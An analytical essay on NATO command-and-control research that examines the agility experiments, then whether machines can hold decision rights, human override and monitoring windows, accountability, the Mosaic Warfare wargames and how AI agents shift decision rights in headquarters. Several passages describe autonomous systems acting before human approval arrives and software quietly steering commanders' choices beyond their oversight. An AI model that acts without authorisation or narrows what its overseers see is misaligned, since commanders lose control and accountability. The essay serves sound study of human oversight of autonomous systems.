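In all but one of the approaches in ELICIT-IDA, agents that only posted facts to websites had higher agility scores than agents that also sent them directly, because the extra messages slowed the network and piled up in inboxes. When the network was damaged, the duplicate messages became useful, since a fact that failed to arrive by one route could arrive by another. An organisation can therefore benefit from changing how it shares information without changing its C2 approach.

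### Which axis matters most

SAS-085 also tried to predict agility from an approach's average position, using the 21 combinations of approach and experiment. Its equation is

agility = 0.030 + 0.460*R* − 0.269*I* + 0.274*D*

where *R* is decision rights, *I* is interactions and *D* is information. For the average position of Edge C2, the formula gives about 0.68, compared with a score of 0.59. For De-Conflicted C2 it gives 0.12, compared with 0.14. The three axes together explained about half the variation in agility, and a curved version of the equation explained 71%.

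The minus sign means that, among collectives with the same rights and information, those with more contact tended to do worse. The researchers suggested that their measures captured how often agents interacted but not how useful the contact was. Beyond some point, more messages only add delay and work, which fits the results for websites and direct messages.

Only the figure for decision rights is statistically significant at the customary 0.05 threshold (*p* = 0.01). The other two have *p*-values of 0.22, which SAS-085 accepted by using a threshold of 0.25. Even the figure for decision rights may reflect the effect of each approach as a whole, because the experimenters set those rights together with rules for planning, contact and sometimes success.

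SAS-065's diagonal implied that an approach needs a balance among the three axes, but the ELICIT-IDA test of this idea was largely circular. The researchers had planned to draw the diagonal through the intended positions, but those did not perform best, so they drew it through the average of the most effective positions instead. Alberts and colleagues explained this choice openly. Runs close to the diagonal achieved 82% of the best effectiveness seen for their approach, and runs further away achieved 36%, but a difference like this would be expected when the diagonal was based on the most effective positions.

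### SAS-085's verdicts

The group graded the support for each hypothesis as follows.

| Hypothesis | Experiments | Case studies |
|---|---|---|
| Each approach has its own region of the space | High | Yes |
| No approach is always the most appropriate | Medium | Not clear |
| Harder situations call for more networked approaches | Medium | Yes |
| More networked approaches are more agile | High | Insufficient |
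| Agility rises along each axis | Medium to high | Not tested |
| More networked approaches hold their positions better | None | Not tested |
| Balanced approaches are more agile | Low, from ELICIT-IDA only | Not tested |
| Better switching increases agility | Not tested | Limited |
| A larger toolkit beats its best single approach | Low | Insufficient |
| Switching requires self-monitoring | Not tested | Yes |

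The remaining two hypotheses concerned six "enablers" of agility, such as flexibility and resilience, and had only limited support from the cases.

SAS-085 concluded that it had substantially validated its model and that NATO should pursue C2 agility with some urgency. The table instead supports giving priority to becoming more networked, for which the evidence is strongest. The evidence is weakest for the benefits of switching between approaches and of having several available, the two ideas that distinguish C2 agility from the older network-centric theory. The group itself advised an organisation that can adopt only one approach to choose the most networked one it can manage.

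### Advantages built into the simulations

Some of the experiments gave networked approaches advantages unrelated to their position in the approach space. In IMAGE, organisations using Conflicted C2 sent units to the worst-off provinces and then chose an activity to improve whatever was in the poorest state. Under Collaborative C2, the program considered every combination of locations and activities and kept those with the greatest impact. Collaborative C2 did better at least partly because the program used a much more thorough planner for it. The designers had also built the scenario so that cooperation significantly improved the chance of success.

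In WISE, the researchers relaxed the rules for opening fire under Collaborative C2 and tightened them under De-Conflicted C2, reasoning that better-informed troops can be surer of their targets. That may be true, but the brigade's task was to defeat insurgents, and looser rules would probably help with that under any C2 approach.

In abELICIT, the definition of success depended on the approach. A De-Conflicted organisation succeeded if all its team leaders solved the problem, a Coordinated one if its coordinator did, and an Edge one if the most common answer to each part was right. Each rule suits its organisation, but scores under different rules cannot be compared fairly.

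The main result holds without these three experiments. ELICIT-IDA used the same measures of success for every approach, and Edge C2 still scored 0.55, against 0.06 for De-Conflicted C2. The approaches ranked in the same order in ELICIT-TRUST and PANOPEA. But these two ELICIT experiments are fact-finding puzzles, and PANOPEA depends heavily on getting alerts to ships in time. The experiments are good evidence for networked C2 when the main obstacle is getting information to the people who need it. They provide much less evidence about missions where everyone knows the facts but disagrees about what to do, or where one hasty local decision could cause a disaster.

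SAS-085 argued that combining experiments reduces bias because the errors of individual designers tend to cancel out. This works for errors in different directions but not for an assumption that all the designers share, and all six experiments took their approaches from the same NATO model. The group's members also selected platforms that researchers had already used for this kind of work, and half of the platforms were versions of ELICIT. The group nevertheless treated its six experiments as a random sample of all the similar experiments that someone could run, which would allow much broader conclusions.

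Some of the people who developed the theory also led individual simulations that tested it. Alberts was responsible for ELICIT-IDA, and SAS-085's co-chair François Bernier ran the IMAGE experiment. They deserve credit for publishing results that weakened their case, including the failed hypothesis about positions and the tiny gain from switching. Still, independent researchers might have questioned the planning rules in IMAGE before anyone ran it.

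The use of software agents also limits the findings. Agents don't get tired, protect their own organisation's budget or distrust a foreign army unless someone programs them to. ELICIT-TRUST included selfish agents, and its scores were lower than ELICIT-IDA's for Collaborative and Edge C2, although the two experiments differed in other ways. Manso recommended using agents for preliminary tests and confirming the findings with people. Because the agents stood in for staff officers, the experiments don't show how people and machines should divide authority.

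The later ELICIT runs for SAS-143 had human players but tested only hierarchies, so they could not confirm or overturn the ranking of approaches. They are still relevant to switching between approaches. SAS-085 had assumed that a collective always knows what circumstances it is in, but the players rated easy and hard versions of the task alike. If that is typical of people under pressure, a real headquarters should expect less than the small gain that SAS-085 calculated for a larger toolkit of approaches.

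## Whether a machine can hold a decision right

SAS-085 used software agents as substitutes for staff officers, so its experiments did not address whether a program can have an officer's authority. Alberts took up that question in 2017, arguing that armed forces were already giving decision rights to machines, often without noticing, and should start doing so deliberately.

### Alberts's argument

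Alberts does not number the steps of his argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. A decision right is the power to make a particular choice on which others then act.
2. Automated and autonomous systems make such choices.
3. People design these systems, put them into service and switch them on, and in doing so they let the systems make the choices.
4. These people are therefore delegating decision rights, whether or not they think of it that way.

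The definition in step 1 allows a machine to hold a decision right. Alberts and Hayes had earlier said that a decision right depends on whether others accept someone as the authority on a choice, and a pilot can accept a landing slot from a program as readily as from a logistician.

Step 2 is easier to dispute. A tripwire that sets off a flare responds to its surroundings, but few people would call that a decision. Alberts distinguishes simple decisions, which pick from alternatives defined in advance, from complex ones, which require the decision-maker to come up with the alternatives. Even the tripwire might count as a simple decision-maker on this account, so a more useful test is how much the designers left open. An engineer who writes "close the valve above 90 degrees" has settled every case beforehand. A program that classifies aircraft by speed, height and radio signals will encounter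 combinations that nobody examined, and it settles those cases itself. The same test applies to people, so a clerk who must stamp every complete form has hardly any decision right either.

The word "delegating" in step 4 is too strong for some cases. To delegate a right, one normally has to hold it and pass it on knowingly. A programmer who sets the filter on a headquarters' message system never held the commander's right to choose which reports matter. But decision rights can also be transferred by custom or by accident, as SAS-065 recognised. The argument therefore still supports a weaker conclusion, that putting a system into service can reallocate decision rights even if nobody delegated them.

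Alberts thought this mostly went unnoticed. Armed forces generally kept robots and other physical machines under some form of direct human control, but paid much less attention to software embedded in their networks. They had traditionally regarded such software as having little autonomy and no override that anyone could use during an operation. He wanted them to check how much autonomy it had in practice.

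Suppose a cyber defence program detects an intrusion and cuts the link between a brigade and its headquarters. The brigade commander now has to make decisions about the troops that headquarters had been making. The program has therefore changed who makes those decisions, even though it decided only whether to cut a network link.

### Automation, autonomy and override

Alberts defines automation as letting a machine make decisions so that people have less thinking to do. An entity has autonomy to the extent that it can act free of outside control or influence. A machine needs automation to have autonomy, but it can be highly automated and have very little autonomy. For example, a program might work out a complete firing plan and then wait for an officer to approve it.

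The reduction in human thinking applies only to the decisions the machine takes over. People may spend the attention they save on other decisions, including whether to override the machine. Alberts cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* to argue that automation does not free people from having to stay engaged. Someone who may need to take over has to keep watching, and needs training and practice to do it well.

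He called these definitions preliminary and promised replacements with metrics. He then mostly reviews existing scales. One, from 2000, has ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Another, which NASA engineers devised in 2003 for designing a crewed spacecraft, has eight levels and grades a system separately on observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A spacecraft could therefore score high on gathering data and low on acting without permission.

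Alberts also offers a table of his own, which links autonomy to the ability of people to intervene.

| Degree of autonomy | Override | Monitoring by people | Information and communications the machine needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Some sensors and communications of its own |
| Limited functional | Hands on | Continuous | Limited access |
| Limited functional plus | Hands off | Continuous | Limited access |
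| Functional | Hands off, by exception only | Limited continuous | Appropriate access |
| Conditional | Under certain conditions | Focused | Extensive access |
| Full | None | Not applicable | Extensive access |

The last column is a useful addition because a machine that nobody corrects has to gather its own information. But the table leaves out how long people have to intervene, so an officer with an hour to stop a machine and an officer with two seconds could both appear under "hands off, by exception only".

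Alberts saw other gaps in the published scales. They describe one machine working with an unspecified number of people, whereas he expected forces to include mixed teams and machine-only teams. They also do not distinguish well enough between kinds of decision, or cover the contact and information each decision requires. Until a scale does so, he argued, nobody can project its levels onto the approach space.

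### The case for keeping authority with people

Many officers would reject step 4. They would argue that authority and accountability should not be separated, and that a court martial cannot try a computer. In their view, the machine performs a task and its commander keeps the right to decide.

Australian military doctrine comes close to this view. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) report in *Meaningful Human Command* that it lists five elements of command: a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and decides and leads. Luzeaux, a French general who advises the head of NATO's transformation command, takes a similar view in *No Trust, No Command*. Luzeaux expects machines to do more of the work of processing information and recommending action. People would increasingly supervise and orchestrate that work, but would keep both authority and accountability.

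A practical advantage of this position is that nobody can escape blame by pointing at the software, but deciding whom to blame is difficult. Nissen and Place (2014), in *Toward Computational Modeling of C2 for Teams of Autonomous Systems and People*, named four candidates for a mission that an aircraft flies by itself: the commander, the operator, the engineer and the manufacturer. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of such a system, so responsibility never disappears. That is true, but if a hundred people made those decisions, we still don't know which of them should answer for a particular death.

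Hepworth and colleagues would let a commander delegate authority to a machine, within limits, while people remain accountable. They call this "human command, AI-supported control" and prefer it to "meaningful human control", in which an operator directly oversees a system and can step in. They argue that constant oversight gives an enemy a radio link to attack and loses the benefit of the machine's speed.

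A fictional evacuation illustrates the idea. A soldier needs surgery, and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. The commander uses a driverless vehicle instead, which offers three routes: a fast one in the open, a partly covered one, and a slow one with good concealment. The commander picks the partly covered route and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If deviating from the route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation.

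On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down, which adds 2–3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway and is already partway round when the commander's approval arrives.

Hepworth and colleagues describe the detour as originally unapproved, and as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show. But the vehicle may not have exceeded its authority, because the order required it to notify the commander, which it tried to do, and did not require it to wait for permission. The late approval could not make the detour the commander's choice, because the vehicle had already driven half of it by the time the answer came.

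The story shows that the arrangement makes sense, but it doesn't show that machines can carry it out, since the fictional vehicle understands its orders only because its inventors wrote it that way. Hepworth and colleagues nevertheless draw on the story to revise an earlier assessment by Robert Bunker, changing the answer on whether machines can follow a commander's intent and mission orders from "yes and no" to "yes". They also cite recent progress in AI, which is relevant evidence.

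In the evacuation, losing contact gives the vehicle more freedom. Luzeaux would instead reduce automation as confidence in the data falls, returning to human validation, more cautious rules or the commander's stated intent. The two rules can conflict, because a vehicle that loses contact also stops receiving news about the enemy. Its information about the threat becomes outdated while its commander cannot validate anything. Luzeaux proposes defining such degraded modes in advance, including who may decide what in each. For the vehicle, that would have meant an order covering what to do if the message failed.

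### Choosing, being authorised and answering

The dispute is easier to settle if one asks separately who makes a choice, who authorised them to make it, and who is accountable for the result.

Suppose a frigate's captain expects an attack and switches the ship's missile defence to automatic. The system now fires at anything that fits its profile of an incoming missile, unless an officer stops it within a few seconds. It shoots down a friendly helicopter.

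Alberts's argument implies that the system held the right to select the target. Someone who thinks only people can hold authority would reply that the captain decided to fire at anything that fit the profile, and the system carried out this decision. Both accounts are incomplete, because the captain made only a general decision and the software, without any human judgment, classified the helicopter as a missile. Investigators who examine only the captain's order will not find out why the software made that error.

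A human gunner with the same orders would also have applied the captain's rule to a particular aircraft, and most people would say that the gunner had some delegated authority to fire. But the gunner would then have to answer for the shot, as the captain would for the order. If software takes the gunner's place, nobody answers for the shot in the same way. Some of that responsibility may pass to the captain, the engineers or the officials who approved the system, but only if somebody assigns it to them.

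A machine can therefore hold a decision right as the approach space uses the term, because the approach space describes who makes the choices that others act on. It can also be authorised, if a person entitled to delegate the choice has done so. It cannot be accountable, because no armed force can meaningfully try, demote or punish a program. People who insist that authority never leaves the commander are usually trying to protect accountability, and they can do that without denying that the machine made the choice.

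Software that only ranks options is a harder case. The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that lets ships share radar data and fire at targets beyond their own line of sight, had such a function by 1995. According to a description Alberts quotes, a designated unit could turn on automated recommendations, calculated for the whole force, about what each ship should engage.

Each captain still formally decides. However, NASA's scale lists ranking options under deciding, with good reason. A captain who rejects the recommendation has no time to redo the calculation and may leave one missile unassigned while two ships engage another, so refusing may be legal but not realistic.

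Ranking options does not necessarily transfer a decision right. Hepworth and colleagues point out that any information can influence the person who receives it, and SAS-050 distinguished decisions that an actor can make from those it can only influence. In the evacuation, the commander compared the three routes, tested how speed would affect the risk of detection and then chose the second. The vehicle influenced that choice but did not make it. However, the vehicle did decide which three routes the commander saw, and the commander could not choose a fourth without knowing about it.

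Several cases show how the answers can come apart.

| Case | Who makes the choice | Who authorised it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence in automatic mode fires at a helicopter | The system | The captain, within the navy's rules | The captain, and perhaps those who designed and approved the system |
| Software ranks targets, and the captain compares them and picks one | The captain | The navy | The captain |
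| Software ranks targets, and the captain accepts the top one with no time to check | In practice, the software | Nobody, since the rules assign the choice to the captain | The captain |
| The vehicle takes the detour while out of contact | The vehicle | The commander, if the order required only notice | The commander |
| The charity's logistician decides which aircraft lands next | The logistician | Nobody | The logistician, and perhaps the airport manager |

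The table includes the logistician because people also make choices that nobody authorised them to make. Machines differ from people in that they can never be accountable for the choices they make.

Luzeaux would require a C2 system to be able to reconstruct "who decided what, under which authority", along with the evidence and the level of confidence. That covers choice and authorisation, and would greatly help an inquiry. But a log might contain the same record of the captain approving a target at 14:02 whether the captain had studied it for ten minutes or pressed the button after one second. In the second case, the log would contain the wrong decision-maker's name.

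### Machines as supervisors and subordinates

In June 2014, Nissen and Place asked when people should work under machines instead of controlling them, for example with a robot as supervisor. They called the usual preference for human control "often naïve" and cited evidence that machines sometimes get better results when people are the subordinates.

Nissen and Place (2014) published their results in December in *Computational Experimentation to Understand C2 for Teams of Autonomous Systems and People*, which reports on simulated surveillance flights from ships. They combined six degrees of aircraft autonomy with four degrees of dependence between aircraft to make 24 conditions. They built more than 36 models and ran each 50 times.

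The missions were planned to last 24 hours. When aircraft worked in separate areas, crewed types took about 30 hours to complete a mission, existing uncrewed types about 34, and imagined future ones about 30. The model's measure of mission risk, which reflects uncorrected mistakes between functions, roughly doubled to more than 70% when crewed and uncrewed aircraft had to fly together and defend one another.

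Nissen and Place attributed the extra four hours largely to the lower skill and experience of the crews who operate uncrewed aircraft, differences they had put into the model themselves. These figures therefore do not show that machine authority slows a mission down. Nissen and Place also used the same naval hierarchy in every condition. No simulated person worked for a machine, so their most original question remained open.

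In *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?*, Kott and Alberts (2017) assumed that some machines would have decision-making responsibilities and asked which responsibilities suited them. They compared people with machines on each function of C2. Alexander Kott was then chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory.

- **Command.** Machines would stick to stated goals and expose inconsistent ones, but people would find it "difficult and infuriating" to state goals formally enough. Machines would also be poor at negotiating roles.
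- **Control.** Machines should adjust plans much faster and find it easier to drop an earlier decision. People would struggle to understand and trust changes made at that speed.
- **Making sense of the situation.** Machines would handle far more data with less bias, but could miss a clever deception or an idea outside their models.
- **Execution.** People would coordinate better, because they can bargain and guess at unstated priorities.

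This comparison favours human command and machine control. However, it is informed opinion without data, and parts of it are out of date. Language models now take instructions in ordinary language, so vague orders no longer stop a machine from acting. The risk now is that the machine will misinterpret them.

Kott and Alberts also propose a rule for allocating decision rights. Whoever holds a decision right should be competent to make the decision and able to interact with the right people and get the necessary information. A machine could meet all three conditions. But none of them covers who will answer for the decision, so a designer who followed only this rule could build an efficient force in which nobody knew who was accountable.

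### What SAS-143 proposed

SAS-143 began from the assumption that machines can hold decision rights. In its 2018 presentation, NATO defined a socio-technical organisation as one that grants significant decision rights and autonomy to non-human intelligent collaborators or autonomous systems. A collaborator must understand complex ideas relevant to its work, adapt to its environment, and combine skill at the task with social and team skills. The frigate's missile defence would not meet this definition, though it could still count as an autonomous system.

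The group's research questions were mostly about the people around the machine. The group asked whether working with a machine collaborator would change how people make decisions and take risks, and whether commanders would understand what it was doing and intended to do, and could step in soon enough. It also asked how the allocation of decision rights should depend on how much people trust the machine, and whether machines could help when one domain moves much faster than another, as cyberspace often does.

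Six of its hypotheses deal directly with machine decision rights.

| Label | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| C1 | The location of a C2 approach in the approach space does not depend on how far decision rights go to non-human entities |
| C2 | Approaches that delegate decision rights to non-human entities are more agile |
| C3 | Such approaches are more efficient when an operation goes to plan, but less efficient when the situation changes |
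| C4 | Will people accept the delegation? (The group worded this one as a question) |
| D2 | Defensive cyber operations in highly contested environments require people to delegate decision rights to non-human entities |
| D4 | Which approach fits which cyberspace operation depends on how far decision rights go to non-human entities |

By November 2018, the group had made only some initial ELICIT runs, which mirrored SAS-085's findings, and said it was ready to begin exploring its hypotheses. NATO C2COE's announcement of the final report includes no results for any of the six hypotheses, so they are best read as conjectures.

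Hypotheses C2 and C3 are in tension because agility means coping with change, but both can be true if the lost efficiency is tolerable. A force that uses twice as much fuel after a surprise but still evacuates the town has succeeded, and its agility score does not fall.

Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, give a reason to doubt C2. They argue that militaries want AI mainly for speed, and that a system built for speed may fail to recognise an unexpected event and make matters worse by continuing to recommend decisions rapidly. They call this a "fragility trap". They did not test the argument experimentally, but it exposes a weakness in how SAS-085 measured agility. Suppose that delegating to machines raises the number of situations a force can handle from 60 to 70 out of 100, but two of the remaining failures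 now lead to an accidental war instead of lost convoys. The agility score would rise, even though few governments would accept that trade-off.

C3 is also hard to reconcile with Kott and Alberts's claim a year earlier that machines should be at their best when plans break down. How well machines cope probably depends on the kind of change. Software can recalculate routes in seconds when a bridge collapses, because it already has a model of roads and bridges. It may do badly when the enemy starts moving supplies in ambulances, if nobody included that possibility in the model.

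Evidence on C4 comes from outside SAS-143 and is mixed. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues found in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* that a robot outperformed a human worker at allocating tasks, and that people preferred to cede control authority to it. However, Hepworth and colleagues cite research by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed the machines than in teams where machines directed the people. The settings may explain the difference, since Gombolay and colleagues were interested in manufacturing, where a bad allocation wastes time, while the cadets had to imagine a machine sending soldiers into danger.

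### Why C1 and D4 can both hold

C1 and D4 look contradictory, because one makes machine decision rights irrelevant and the other makes them important. But they are about different relationships:

C1: position of an approach = *f*(decision rights, interactions, information)

D4: fitting approach = *g*(operation, share of decision rights that machines hold)

Suppose a malicious program is spreading across forty military networks. A central team of analysts could not examine all forty in time, so each network's own staff need the right to disconnect their network. If the central team had software that could inspect every network within seconds, it could keep that right and use it well. The centralised approach has the same position in the approach space in both cases, as C1 requires, but whether it suits the attack depends on who or what makes the decisions, as D4 requires.

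Nissen and Place's simulations fit this pattern, although they did not test it. Nissen and Place kept the naval hierarchy fixed while the aircraft became more autonomous, and concluded that the navy should consider redesigning the hierarchy to suit uncrewed flights.

C1 depends on treating software as a participant. If one of ten officers holds every decision right and a program replaces that officer, one participant in ten still holds them all. An analyst who counts only people would find nine participants and no decision rights. C1 also does not cover what happens after the handover. The program may need data that the officer never asked for, and may not make the phone calls that kept the other nine informed. The force would then move along the interaction and information axes, even though replacing the officer did not by itself move it.

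## Where human command and machine control fall in the space

In *Mosaic Warfare*, Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) proposed that software should plan the use of whole forces while people set the tasks and approve the plans. This would be a much larger change than replacing one officer with a program. They wrote the study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that came up with the mosaic concept, paid for it.

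The United States military now relies on fairly small numbers of large, expensive, multi-purpose ships, aircraft and army formations. Clark and colleagues would replace some of these with many smaller units that each do one or two things, and recombine them for each task. For example, a frigate and several uncrewed vessels might replace three destroyers. The proposal needs software because no human staff could keep up with so many units.

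### From task order to plan

The process runs like this:

1. The commander works out an overall approach and enters the tasks. A task order gives the nature, place, timing and priority of a task and how much risk is acceptable. The commander also enters an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness.
2. The software identifies the units it can reach and keeps their number manageable. The commander chooses which of them to make available.
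3. The software asks those units for bids. A unit's bid reflects how close it is, what it can do and what condition it is in.
4. The software combines the bids into one or more complete plans, with units, tactics and movements for every task.
5. The commander and staff check the plans against the strategy and pick one. If none will do, the commander changes the task orders and runs the software again.
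6. Human staff send out the orders, or the software does once people trust it enough. Units then work on their own and report when they finish or when something the commander listed in advance happens, such as the arrival of an unexpected enemy force.

Clark and colleagues compare this to a ride-sharing app, where the passenger names a destination and the software finds a driver.

The commander makes the first and last decisions, but step 2 gives the software more authority than it seems to. Armed forces normally decide who commands whom, then try to build a communications network to match. Clark and colleagues would reverse this order in what they call "Context-Centric C3" (the third C is communications). Who commands whom would depend on which links still work. If jamming splits a force, the software divides it into cells, each under its own commander, who may be very junior.

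The software would then be allocating decision rights among people. Under the functional definition, setting roles is part of command, so this part of "machine control" is machine command unless the senior commander has decided in advance who takes over which units.

Hepworth and colleagues note that NATO has made mission command its overarching command philosophy. Under it, a leader sets out the intent and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Clark and colleagues wanted to fix a weakness in this approach. A junior officer who loses contact with headquarters has no planning staff and may fall back on habits that an enemy can predict. Software could do the staff's work, but it could also make officers predictable if an enemy obtained a copy and worked out what it would recommend.

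### What the wargames found

Clark and colleagues tested the idea in three wargames set in about 2035. The scenarios were an evacuation from the Democratic Republic of Congo, a fight with a regional power that was attacking its neighbours, and an assault on a network of sensors and missiles in East Africa. A traditional team planned with a conventional force and staff. The mosaic team had a command cell and three planning cells. Each planning cell had a third of the mosaic units and a simplified version of the software, which offered three plans at a time.

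The mosaic players planned faster and at a steadier pace, and in the second and third games they carried out more actions at once. In the third and hardest game, only the mosaic side reached its objectives, in two of the three phases. It lost more units than the traditional team, but most of them were small or uncrewed, and in total they cost less than a third as much as the traditional team's losses.

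These results have large limitations, most of which Clark and colleagues describe. The games were designed as if engineers had already solved the problems of logistics, communications, machine control and autonomy. The enemy followed a script. The mosaic planning cells had more people than the traditional team, which may explain some of the extra actions.

The mosaic side also had a different force and a different way of planning, so the games can't show how much of its success came from the software. The third game suggests that ordinary delegation accounts for part of it. Returning players on the traditional team left more of the tactics to subordinate units, and the gap between the teams in number of actions narrowed. The improvement didn't last, because as losses mounted the team had to think harder about tactics, and its fifth turn took so long to plan that it had no time for a sixth.

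How the players approved plans matters most for machine authority. Clark and colleagues had hypothesised that commanders could come to trust the software, and they found that players quickly accepted most of what it proposed. But a player who disliked all three plans could not write another and could only change the task orders and try again. This rule was meant to keep players from returning to familiar tactics.

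The software gave each plan a score, called a figure of merit. Players focused on this score when choosing a plan, although it did not truly measure what the force could do. Some players asked for a detailed account of how a plan would work, which the game version could not provide. Clark and colleagues concede that players tended to accept the software's force packages and tactics "without significant question or analysis".

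That is weak evidence of trust, because people in a game with no real casualties and no way to write their own plan have little reason to cause delays. And if a player simply picks the highest of three scores, one more line of code could do the same.

### A minefield and forty boats

Suppose a multinational force has to clear mines from a strait. One commander runs the operation with a planning program and forty uncrewed boats that search for mines. Two allied contingents take part, one with divers who disarm the mines and the other with frigates to guard the strait. The commander's country owns twenty of the boats, and each ally owns ten.

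This force's place in the approach space depends on how the boats get their orders and on which version of the decision-rights axis one uses. One decision right is the choice of which boat searches where. The fraction of the 44 participants who hold this right measures how widely the force spreads it. Those participants are the commander, the program, the forty boats and the leaders of the two contingents. The fraction of the forty boats that the three countries let the collective assign measures how much the countries have ceded.

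| Who assigns the boats | Spread of the right | Ceded to the collective | Nearest named approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared program assigns all forty | 1/44 = 0.02 | 40/40 = 1 | Collaborative C2, if the three countries set the tasks together |
| The boats settle tasks among themselves | 40/44 = 0.91 | 40/40 = 1 | Edge C2 |
| Each country assigns its own, and only the commander's uses the program | 3/44 = 0.07 | 0/40 = 0 | De-Conflicted C2 |

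Suppose every boat and ship can see the same sonar picture and contact every other, but one program chooses all the search areas. Information and interaction are then wide. If we measure how widely decision rights are spread, the force is well off the diagonal, like the flood response in which everyone could see the gauges but only the minister could open the gate. The same force is close to the diagonal, near the far end of all three axes, if we instead measure how far decision rights have been ceded.

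It still differs from Collaborative C2, because the program never gives the three countries back the right to adjust their own parts of the plan. If a frigate captain sees one of their own contingent's boats drifting into a shipping lane, the captain has to ask for a change.

If only technicians from the commander's country can change how the program weighs risk against speed, the allies have given control of their boats to that country rather than to the collective, but the ceding score is 1 in both cases.

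If the boats trade search areas with one another as they go, the force looks much more like Edge C2. Nobody runs a formal allocation process, and the boat that makes one choice may have no part in the next. SAS-143's slides for NATO include a similar hypothesis, that large numbers of non-human entities could bring about harmonisation by synchronising themselves.

But an Edge collective also depends on rights that people hold even when they don't use them, and the divers' leader in the strait may have no way to redirect a boat. The score of 0.91 comes entirely from the boats, and an analyst who counted only the commander and the two contingent leaders would get zero out of three.

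It is also debatable whether the forty boats count as forty participants. If they run identical software, one faulty update could make all of them ignore the same type of mine, whereas forty officers who learned from the same manual might still disagree. But each boat senses a different patch of water and bids accordingly. It makes sense to count the boats as forty participants when assessing local knowledge, but as one when assessing the chance of catching a shared mistake.

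In the last arrangement, the program serves one country, and a line on the chart gives each country its own part of the strait. This is De-Conflicted C2 both before and after the commander's country buys the program. The collective's position need not change, because the axes describe relations between entities. Inside the commander's headquarters, the program may have taken over a job that five officers used to share. That is a big change on the spread measure for the headquarters, but it would not appear on a plot of the collective.

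If a program finishes its part of the strait early, the commander might ask for a new boundary every hour instead of every week. The countries would then have more contact, and the collective would move along the interaction axis.

Neither measure separates all three arrangements clearly. The first and third have almost the same spread, and the first and second have identical ceding scores.

SAS-143 itself had doubts about using one cube for everything. Its slides keep the cube for an entity's internal approach but put a question mark beside two options for arrangements between entities: changing or adding to the existing dimensions, or finding a new concept.

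The arrangement that Clark and colleagues proposed combines features of two rows. Their software assigns the units, as in the first row, but the units suggest and refine their own tactics, which is closer to the second. When jamming splits the force into cells during an operation, one assignment process becomes several, and the force moves toward the distributed end of the decision-rights axis.

This switching resembles what NATO's maturity model requires at the higher levels, but the software switches based on which links are working, not which approach suits the mission. A cell that has lost contact with headquarters may be the least suited to decide whether to sink a fishing boat.

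### Approval, objection and silence

In the planning stage of a mosaic operation, nothing happens until the commander chooses. But under "positive control" in NATO's maturity model, the partners' arrangements go ahead unless the superior monitoring them objects.

A mosaic plan becomes more like positive control once it is under way, though with less supervision. Units report only when they finish or when one of the commander's listed conditions occurs. Under positive control, a superior is supposed to know what the partners are arranging, while a mosaic commander may not hear about a change that nobody thought to list.

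Positive control also assumes that the superior can keep up. Suppose the boats in the strait may swap search areas and the commander has ten seconds to cancel any swap. At three swaps an hour, the commander can think about each one, and silence is a reasonable sign of consent, but at three swaps a second, the commander will miss nearly all of them. In both cases, the record would contain a long list of swaps and no objections, as it would if the commander's radio had failed.

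A position in the approach space does not distinguish these cases because it leaves out whether a person or a machine holds a right, how fast the choices come, and whether silence counts as consent. To add this information, one can record who holds each important right, how long anyone else has to object, and what happens if nobody answers. In the strait, the rule might be that if nobody answers, a swap goes ahead but a mine is never detonated.

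Machines may hold decision rights even when the commander retains all authority. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) proposes organising AI agents as subordinates, with commanders owning every authority and risk. Nichols runs dozens of agents at home to find underpriced computer hardware, and they keep working when Nichols is out of reach. Nichols is responsible for what they buy, but if rights are judged by who exercises them, the agents hold the right to choose it.

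### If position does not depend on the holder

Under SAS-143's hypothesis C1, giving decision rights to machines does not affect where an approach lies in the space. In the first row of the table, for example, one of 44 participants assigns the boats, whether that participant is the program or the commander.

If C1 is true, the approach space can describe both human command and machine control without new axes. Researchers could then run an experiment with two forces at the same position in the space, one with officers assigning the boats and one with software, and more easily attribute any difference in results to the change of decision-maker.

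It would also mean that a force could hand more and more decisions to machines over ten years without moving in the approach space. A defence minister could truthfully tell parliament that the force still used Coordinated C2 without revealing anything about the software's role. Allies who wanted to limit machine authority would have to write those limits separately, because an agreement on a C2 approach would not contain them.

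### How AI agents can shift all three axes

C1 compares two holders of the same right. Bringing software into a real headquarters usually changes other things as well. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, discuss AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources and tools. They argue that agents shift all three dimensions of the approach space at once, often without the organisation having made any explicit decision to change. They give one mechanism for each axis:

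- **Decision rights.** An agent chooses which sources to consult, and this determines what information the commander has to reason with. If the program in the strait keeps sending boats to recheck the eastern channel, the commander will soon be choosing among plans for the eastern channel.
- **Interactions.** When one agent divides work among others, it handles exchanges that used to go through staff officers. The divers' planner no longer calls the frigates' planner, because both now send their requests to the program.
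- **Information.** An agent with a lasting memory carries context from one watch to the next. An officer who comes on duty at midnight inherits a week of details that earlier officers would have taken to bed with them, including any mistakes.

In the first mechanism, the agent that picks the sources takes over the right to decide where to look, which an officer would hold in a conventional headquarters. This mechanism is the most open to challenge because the agent only influences the commander's choice of plan.

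Richard and colleagues do not say which way each axis moves. In the strait, information would spread more widely, while contact between people would narrow to a star with the program at its centre and some decision rights would become more concentrated. If this is typical, agents will push a headquarters off the diagonal, and calling the result "more networked" or "less networked" will leave out most of what has changed.

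All this is inferred from how agents work. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested how agents strain those practices. Their claim about the three axes rests on a short argument, but it is convincing enough that a headquarters should record its position in the space before it installs an agent, and again a few months later.

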